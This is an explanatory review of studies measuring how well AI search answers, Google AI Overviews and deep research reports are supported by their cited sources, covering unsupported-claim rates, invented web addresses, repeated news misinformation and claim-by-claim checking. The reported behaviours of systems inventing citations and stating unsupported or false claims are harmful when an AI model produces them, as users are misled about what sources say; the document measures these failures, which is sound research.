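Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, using queries that Google listed as trending in the United States. They ran each search in a fresh browser with no history. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of the searches, including 64.7% of those that were questions and 9.5% of those that were not.

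The team had an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single claims. Grok then compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gives that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
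| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one source and 7.0% were absent from the retrieved text.

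This standard is fairly lenient. A stricter reader might reject the claim about when the Oscars end, and counting all the vague claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%. A claim can also pass with the wrong link, because Grok checked each claim against every page cited in the overview. "Brekke studied at Aberdeen" would pass with a link to the press release, as long as the overview cited the alumni page elsewhere.

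Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, checked Grok's work. Grok extracted 1,379 claims from a sample of 100 overviews. Only 24 were faulty, but it missed about one fact in six. The students also reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 verdicts of ambiguous, incorrect or omitted, and thought the other two labels were too favorable. So when Grok flagged a claim, it was very probably right about the text it had. The check is weaker for claims that passed, because the students reviewed only 40 of those 87,204 verdicts, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

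Grok did not have all the text, however, because Xu and colleagues could not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the team saved the pages, which is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported.

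Even 5.3% is hard to reconcile with Google's description. Some of the claims missing from the cited pages could have come from pages Gemini retrieved but did not cite, since models often retrieve more pages than they link to. That would not explain the 2.7% that contradict a page the overview cites.

### How many overviews contain an unsupported claim

The overviews averaged about 13 claims each. By the formula for independent errors, an 11% rate would leave this share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim:

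1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 78%

Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of the overviews they could check were fully supported, so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim.

The formula gives too high a figure because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. If a forecast changes after an overview appears, the overview's temperature, wind speed and chance of rain can all become unsupported, and a model that mixes up two events may get several details wrong. The 10,816 unsupported claims came from 4,350 overviews, an average of about 2.5 each. In 64 overviews, no claim had support. Differences in length between overviews also lower the share.

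When a query produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links was identical in 0.24%. The two answers may therefore have different faults.

### Credible sources without better support

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines several ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page, though one of three alternative indexes did not show this advantage. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear among those first-page results.

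Yet the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. This makes sense if most failures involve details missing from the source, since even an excellent source can leave them out.

The finding is only a correlation, and the index covers about 60% of the cited links and rates whole sites rather than individual pages. But if the finding holds, Google can't fix unsupported claims by preferring more reputable sites.

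### Correct answers that the links don't support

At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran another test of AI Overviews, using the 4,326 short questions of SimpleQA. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reprints the newspaper's report. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

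These figures mean that the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. The newer system was right more often, but its links were less useful for checking its answers.

More searching would help in some cases and not in others, as two of the wrong answers show. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987. It linked to an undated Facebook page, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986, so a further search might have settled the matter. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, although it had already found and linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him.

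A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google responded similarly to a critical report on child safety in July, complaining of "ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*).

Errors in SimpleQA could well distort the 91% figure, but they are unlikely to explain the fall in support, since Oumi used the same test both times. The objection that the queries are unrealistic is weak for the study by Xu and colleagues, who took theirs from Google's own list of trends.

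### Medical questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited Google's AI overviews on health questions. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote scoring criteria for each question. For example, one criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

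Google showed an AI overview for 96.4% of the questions. About 9% of these overviews had no links, and the share was highest, at 17.6%, for questions where a poor answer could do the most harm. Overviews without links also tended to answer longer questions, so the risk may not explain the missing links.

Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages linked to it using HallOumi, a small model that Oumi built for this purpose. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the linked pages recommended.

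HallOumi is too strict. The researchers labelled 100 statements themselves, and in 16 of the 19 cases where they disagreed with HallOumi, they found support that it had missed. After correcting for this, they estimate that 56.7% of the linked statements had support, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no link. (Oumi's figures for the Times probably overstate the lack of support too, since they came from the same classifier.)

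Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. But their sample had only 74 health overviews, all for trending queries, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and were often complicated. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page in the overview, not just the one linked to the claim.

Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews using the doctors' criteria. In an earlier set of graded examples, its grades had matched doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

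Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out, so the scores suggest more false statements than there were. Overviews are also shorter than the answers that HealthBench was designed to grade. In emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews referred the user to care with suitable urgency. More worryingly, of the 2,065 overviews for which the doctors had named a particular false or dangerous statement to avoid, 22.2% contained such a statement.

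Overviews with better support were no more accurate or complete. The correlation was 0.01 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but it rose to 0.06 for short, single questions. Overviews without links scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 39.2% for those with links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus. Gemini may rely mostly on its parameters rather than the pages. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. If either of the last two explanations is right, another search might improve the links without changing the advice. Testing this would require comparing Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval, which an outside auditor of Google's results page can't do.

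### False claims put to four chatbots

Chatbots have been easier to audit when they are certain to search, which users can ensure by switching search on. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They put each claim to the assistants in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to verify it and three from a user who already believed it. They used the assistants' public websites in the second half of 2025.

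Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, split the answers into claims and compared each with the most relevant passages from the cited pages:

| Assistant | Sources cited per conversation | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 82.8% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 74.1% |

Between 14% and 26% of the claims lacked support, even though search was always on. The exact rates are less certain than those of Xu and colleagues because nobody checked Llama's results for these answers by hand. Llama also received only five short passages per claim, so it may have missed support elsewhere on a page.

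GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources as Perplexity, but its answers were no better supported. In Peec AI's records from April 2026, Perplexity also sent fewer queries per prompt than ChatGPT. This is some evidence against the idea that the product that searches least must go furthest beyond its sources, but it is weak because the assistants differ in many other ways and the number of links cited doesn't show how many searches were run.

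Support from a source also counts for less if the source is unreliable. Vykopal and colleagues found that the assistants seldom relied on sites with a poor record for accuracy. When Qwen Chat did cite one, about 60% of the factual claims in its answer were based on such sites.

### News

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the best-known audit of chatbots and news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and judged more than 3,000 answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, found in 31% of answers, followed by factual errors in 20% and missing context in 14%. When minor faults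 are included, 81% of answers had a problem, according to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that the problem did not depend on language or territory.

The 45% could include answers that left out context or cited a poor source, even if every sentence was true, so it is not a rate of fabrication. The 20% with accuracy problems is closer to a fabrication rate, though it would also include outdated facts and misread articles. In the BBC's own earlier study, 51% of answers had significant problems and about a fifth contained factual errors, according to Tech.co's *Study* (2025).

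The EBU and the BBC do not appear to have repeated the audit in 2026. In a newer study, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure is higher than the EBU's 20%, but it covers a single contentious subject and counts any error, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots have become worse.

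NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* that chatbots declined to respond 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the rate at which they repeated false information nearly doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard blames live web search, which gave the chatbots material on every story, some of it from propaganda sites. That explanation fits the drop in abstention that Xie and colleagues measured, but the companies changed much else about their chatbots between NewsGuard's two tests.

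By August 2026, chatbots seem to have become better at this kind of question. NPR and NewsGuard asked them about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published less favourable results the same month. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and reports that they gave misinformation both before and after it had written about the claims (Full Fact, 2026). Examples like these can't establish an error rate. The title of the first report from Full Fact's new benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that answers may also differ from one day to the next.

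Before Full Fact wrote about a claim, a chatbot may have found nothing online that corrected it. But the lack of a published correction can't explain the errors that chatbots made afterwards, because by then at least one page corrected the claim.

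## Quick search compared with deep research

Google, OpenAI and Perplexity offer both ordinary search and deep research, which produces long cited reports. Researchers can give both modes the same questions and check the citations. These comparisons come closest to showing whether deeper searching reduces unsupported claims in real products. But the modes differ in more than the number of searches, and most published results are for products from 2025.

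### Citation accuracy in both modes

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots 100 research tasks written by experts, half in English and half in Chinese. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pair each statement in an answer with the page cited for it and check whether the page supported it. In a trial on 100 pairs, its verdicts matched people's on 96% of the pairs people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

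The tests took place in April and May 2025 and covered both modes for three companies. The search models could run at most five searches where their settings allowed a cap.

| Company | Citation accuracy, search | Citation accuracy, deep research | Supported citations per answer, search | Supported citations per answer, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.8% | 81.4% | 32.9 | 111.2 |
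| OpenAI (GPT-4o for search) | 88.4% | 78.0% | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity (Sonar Pro for search) | 78.7% | 90.2% | 14.7 | 31.3 |

Google's citation accuracy was about the same in both modes. With deep research, OpenAI's was about ten points lower and Perplexity's was almost twelve points higher.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (94.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (93.7%) had the best scores in the test, both using ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research scored 78.0%. The difference doesn't show that searching less is safer, because the company and the model differ as well as the mode, and the results include no deep research mode from Anthropic.

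The measure also covers only cited statements, so doubtful claims without a citation don't lower a model's score. But a model that cites no sources at all for a task scores 0% on it.

### More unsupported claims at a lower rate

Suppose a user asks about the history of the National Tidal Survey, once with quick search and once with deep research. The quick answer contains 10 claims, of which 2 (20%) lack support. The deep research report contains 100 claims, of which 8 (8%) lack support. Any single claim is more likely to have support in the report, but a user who pastes the whole report into a briefing includes four times as many unsupported claims as if they had pasted the quick answer. The report would contain fewer unsupported claims than the quick answer only if its rate were below 2%.

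By a rough count from Du and colleagues' figures, deep research raised the number of unsupported citations per answer from about 7 to 25 for Google and from less than 1 to about 12 for OpenAI. For Perplexity, the number fell slightly, from about 4 to 3, even though its deep research reports had twice as many supported citations.

Deep research products also differ from one another in how many unconfirmed statements their reports contain. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an automated check confirmed about 76% of the statements in DeepSeek's reports and about the same share in Gemini's. DeepSeek's reports averaged 25 statements, with about 6 unconfirmed, while Gemini's averaged 87, with about 20 unconfirmed.

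Someone who relies on a whole report is affected more by the total number of claims that go beyond the sources than by their rate, but the rate matters more to someone looking up one fact.

### Statements that no listed source supports

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also checked statements without citations. They used scripts to put 303 questions to public websites in August 2025. Of these, 168 were one-sided questions on debated subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

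They turned every answer into two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the answer lists. The citation table marks which sources each statement cites. The support table marks which sources back the statement, whether or not it cites them. Two measures follow from these tables:

- Citation accuracy is the number of cells marked in both tables, divided by the number marked in the citation table.
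- The unsupported share is the number of relevant statements with no mark in the support table, divided by the number of relevant statements. (A greeting or a closing remark is not relevant.)

If an answer cites the press release for Hanne Brekke's Aberdeen degree, but only the alumni page, which the answer also lists, mentions the degree, the statement counts as supported and the citation as inaccurate.

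GPT-5 filled in the support table. Its verdicts on 100 cases correlated at 0.62 with human annotators' verdicts, which is only moderate agreement. About 15% of the pages would not open, so a statement whose only support was on one of those pages would count as unsupported.

| Product | Statements per answer | Unsupported share | Citation accuracy | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search | 34.9 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 16.4% |
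| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 15.2% |
| You.com, deep research | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 5.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 11.2% |

The paper's text gives ranges for the other search modes. Between 23% and 47% of statements from You.com and Perplexity were unsupported, and citation accuracy was 40% to 68% for You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Compared with search mode, deep research had a far lower share of unsupported statements for GPT-5 but a far higher share for You.com and Perplexity.

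Even GPT-5 made more unsupported statements in its deep research reports than in its search answers. About 14 statements per search answer were relevant (only 41.1% of the total), and about 8 of those lacked support. Each deep research report had about 124 relevant statements, and about 15 lacked support.

Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports had about seven relevant statements each, almost none of them supported, yet 58% of its citations were accurate, which requires the source to support the statement. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had classified as filler, or came from a small number of reports. GPT-5 was instructed that a sentence with a citation is almost never filler, so it may have sorted the statements badly. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its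 table and 40.3% in its text. The range of 40% to 80% in its summary depends on the lower value.

An answer counts as overconfident if it gives only one side of a debated question and its tone gets the highest score for confidence. Deep research barely changed how often GPT-5 was overconfident. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to over 83% of these questions and sounded very confident in over 90%, so at least 73% of its answers were both. With deep research, only 5.6% of Perplexity's answers were overconfident, although 63.1% were still one-sided. Its deep research reports sounded more cautious than its quick answers but, if the table is right, had much less support.

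### Dead links and invented addresses

A citation can also fail because the page does not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each web address in answers that Du and colleagues had collected. They counted an address as dead if it returned an error or did not connect. They did not count sites that refused access as dead, because many academic publishers block automated requests.

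Rao and colleagues then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed, and they classed any address without one as invented. They describe their rates as conservative, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, which would make the rate too high.

| Product | Addresses per answer | Dead | Invented |
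|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o, search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI, deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research addresses, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's deep research agent invented addresses at a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI search models in the study.

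None of GPT-4o's dead addresses had ever been in the archive, which suggests the model wrote them without retrieving a page. About two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's deep research had once worked. Some of those pages may have disappeared after deep research cited them but before the test.

Here too, OpenAI's deep research had a lower rate of invented addresses but a higher number of them, averaging 1.4 per report compared with about 0.3 per GPT-4o search answer. Gemini's reports averaged about 15.

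Rao and colleagues point out that tests of whether a page supports a claim generally assume the page exists. If a test skips pages that don't open, invented addresses never count against the model, and its citation accuracy looks too high.

### Comparisons that keep the model the same

Most of these comparisons changed more than the amount of searching. OpenAI's deep research ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model, while its search answers came from GPT-4o. Deep research modes also have their own instructions, which call for long reports. A difference in how well sources support the answers could come from the model, the instructions, or the extra searching.

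*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, removes one of these differences. Its 100 tasks come from difficult requests that users made to Perplexity's deep research, and each has about 39 grading criteria written by experts. About five of these criteria concern citation quality, which here means citing the right primary sources. This is different from support, because a report that accurately cites a newspaper for a company's profits could still lose points for not citing the company's accounts.

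Perplexity's deep research can run on Anthropic's models, so the benchmark compares it with the same models using Anthropic's ordinary search tool:

| Model and setup | Citation quality | Factual accuracy | Tokens read per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 42.1% | 46.7% | 669,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Perplexity deep research | 62.5% | 62.9% | 768,555 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, search | 56.2% | 57.9% | 691,338 |
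| Claude Opus 4.6, Perplexity deep research | 64.6% | 67.9% | 778,711 |

The 64.6% was the best citation score of any system. Gemini's deep research scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's scored 45.8% with o3.

The choice of model can't explain Perplexity's advantage in this table, and the amount of reading probably doesn't explain much of it, because the ordinary search setup already processed almost 700,000 tokens per task and deep research processed only 13% to 15% more. Perplexity's search engine or instructions may have made the difference. Perplexity also has an interest in the result, since it designed the test and sells the winning product. But it sent tasks back for revision if its own system scored above 90% on them, which would have worked against it.

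Later results on the same benchmark are higher, but they are overall scores, so they don't show whether citations improved. Steel.dev lists 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, from a test that Anthropic ran with its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The score depends heavily on the judge, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with that judge and 58.8% with a Gemini model.

The most direct test of extra search rounds is in *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same 16 models on 2,000 questions with both single-pass and iterative retrieval. In single-pass retrieval, each model received the top 15 results and wrote its report. In iterative retrieval, it could refine its search questions for up to three rounds. The citation score, from 0 to 20, depends on whether the report cites the key pieces of evidence and uses them correctly.

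With iterative retrieval, the average citation score rose from 6.4 to 6.8 on questions about Wikipedia articles and from 3.6 to 3.9 on questions about research papers. On each set, nine models improved and seven got worse. Among the newest models, Grok 4.5 improved from 6.6 to 9.2 on the Wikipedia questions and from 3.3 to 4.5 on the research paper questions. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 8.21 to 8.40 on the first set but fell from 4.55 to 3.90 on the second.

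So when the model stayed the same, extra rounds improved citations only slightly on average. But three rounds is far fewer than a deep research product may run, and the iterative procedure also gave the models more material to read. The scores don't show what share of claims lacked support.

The software around the model can matter more than the model or the number of search rounds. In *DREAM* (2026), an open-source deep research system running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on a citation measure because it rarely linked its claims to particular sources.

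Few comparisons cover the newest models. Even *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark from November 2026, includes results for OpenAI's o3 deep research. It also warns that scores from different benchmarks can be compared only after allowing for differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

A better test would give one model the same instructions and length limit each time, vary only the maximum number of searches, and check every claim. None of these studies did that, and HalluHard only compared answers written with search to answers written without it.

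### Why a longer search can leave more unsupported claims

A longer report has more claims that can fail, and the share that fail can also rise because the model has to match each sentence to a passage among far more text. If a model has read 40 pages about the Tidal Survey, the one line about Brekke's degree may be hundreds of thousands of tokens back when the model writes her biography. Some systems also replace older text with a summary when the context fills up, which is called compaction. A summary might keep the word "Aberdeen" but lose the address of the page it came from, so the model would have to guess which link to attach.

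Sun and colleagues found that models struggled most with picking out the key evidence from a large pool and combining it into claims it supported. Extra rounds did not consistently help the models find more of the key evidence. They mainly helped the models leave more irrelevant material out of their reports.

There is some evidence that compaction does little harm. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on Perplexity's benchmark with compaction at 200,000 tokens and 80.6% without it. Citations make up only about an eighth of the grading criteria, though, so citation quality could have dropped without much effect on the overall score.

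Merging pages causes a different error. Suppose the alumni page says Brekke graduated from Aberdeen, and a conference page says she joined a Bergen institute in 2004. A report might combine these as "After graduating from Aberdeen in 2004, Brekke moved to Bergen." Each page supports part of the sentence, but neither gives the year of her degree. A quick answer that used only one of the pages could not have contained this error. Hirsch and colleagues found that most errors in the open-source system AI-Q arose at its coordinating agent, and merging may be one reason.

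Rao and colleagues suggest that a model may merge addresses in the same way, combining patterns from several real ones into one that looks right but leads nowhere. They could not test this because the companies do not reveal how their systems attach links. They think OpenAI's lower rate may mean that its system cites only pages it has visited.

Some of the apparent loss may come from the checking method, because the judges compared each statement with one page at a time. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can therefore fail both checks, and long reports probably contain more such sentences than quick answers.

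### Checking each claim after drafting

A system can check its own draft claim by claim, much as HalluHard's judge does, before the user sees the report. If a cited page does not exist or does not support the claim, the system looks for another source, rewrites the claim to match the evidence, or deletes it. It then checks any claim or link it changed.

For the merged sentence about Brekke, step 3 would show that neither page gives 2004 as the year of her degree, and step 4 would remove the date. This takes more work than another general search, but it targets a specific gap.

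To estimate roughly how much the check could achieve, suppose a draft has 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and the checker is as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the trial by Du and colleagues. It would catch about 18 of the 20 unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 3 of the 80 supported ones. Deleting every flagged claim would leave about 78, fewer than 2 of them unsupported. The benefit would be smaller if the checker tended to miss the writer's errors, which is more likely when one model does both jobs.

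The best measured results cover only whether the cited page exists. Rao and colleagues built a small program called urlhealth, which reports whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy of the page. They gave it to three models with web search, which used it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

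The true rates after checking are probably somewhat higher. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the rates. Part of the improvement may come from a change in what the researchers counted. For the earlier answers by GPT-5.1 and Claude, they took addresses from the record of search results, which can include pages a model found but never cited. They counted about 46 addresses per question for GPT-5.1 in those answers and 11 in the experiment with the checking tool.

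Access to a checking tool is also not enough if the model does not use the tool's results. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool for up to 14 rounds but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. In the final answers, 7.5% of the addresses still did not work.

A working link shows only that the page exists, so this experiment doesn't measure whether checking reduces unsupported claims. On that question, Rao and colleagues cite AGREE, a 2024 method that trains a model to identify its own unsupported statements and retrieve more evidence for them. It raised citation recall, roughly the share of statements that their citations support, by 16 to 37 percentage points over methods that used instructions alone. The gain reflects both training and extra retrieval, and it comes from tests on fixed document collections, where every cited source exists.
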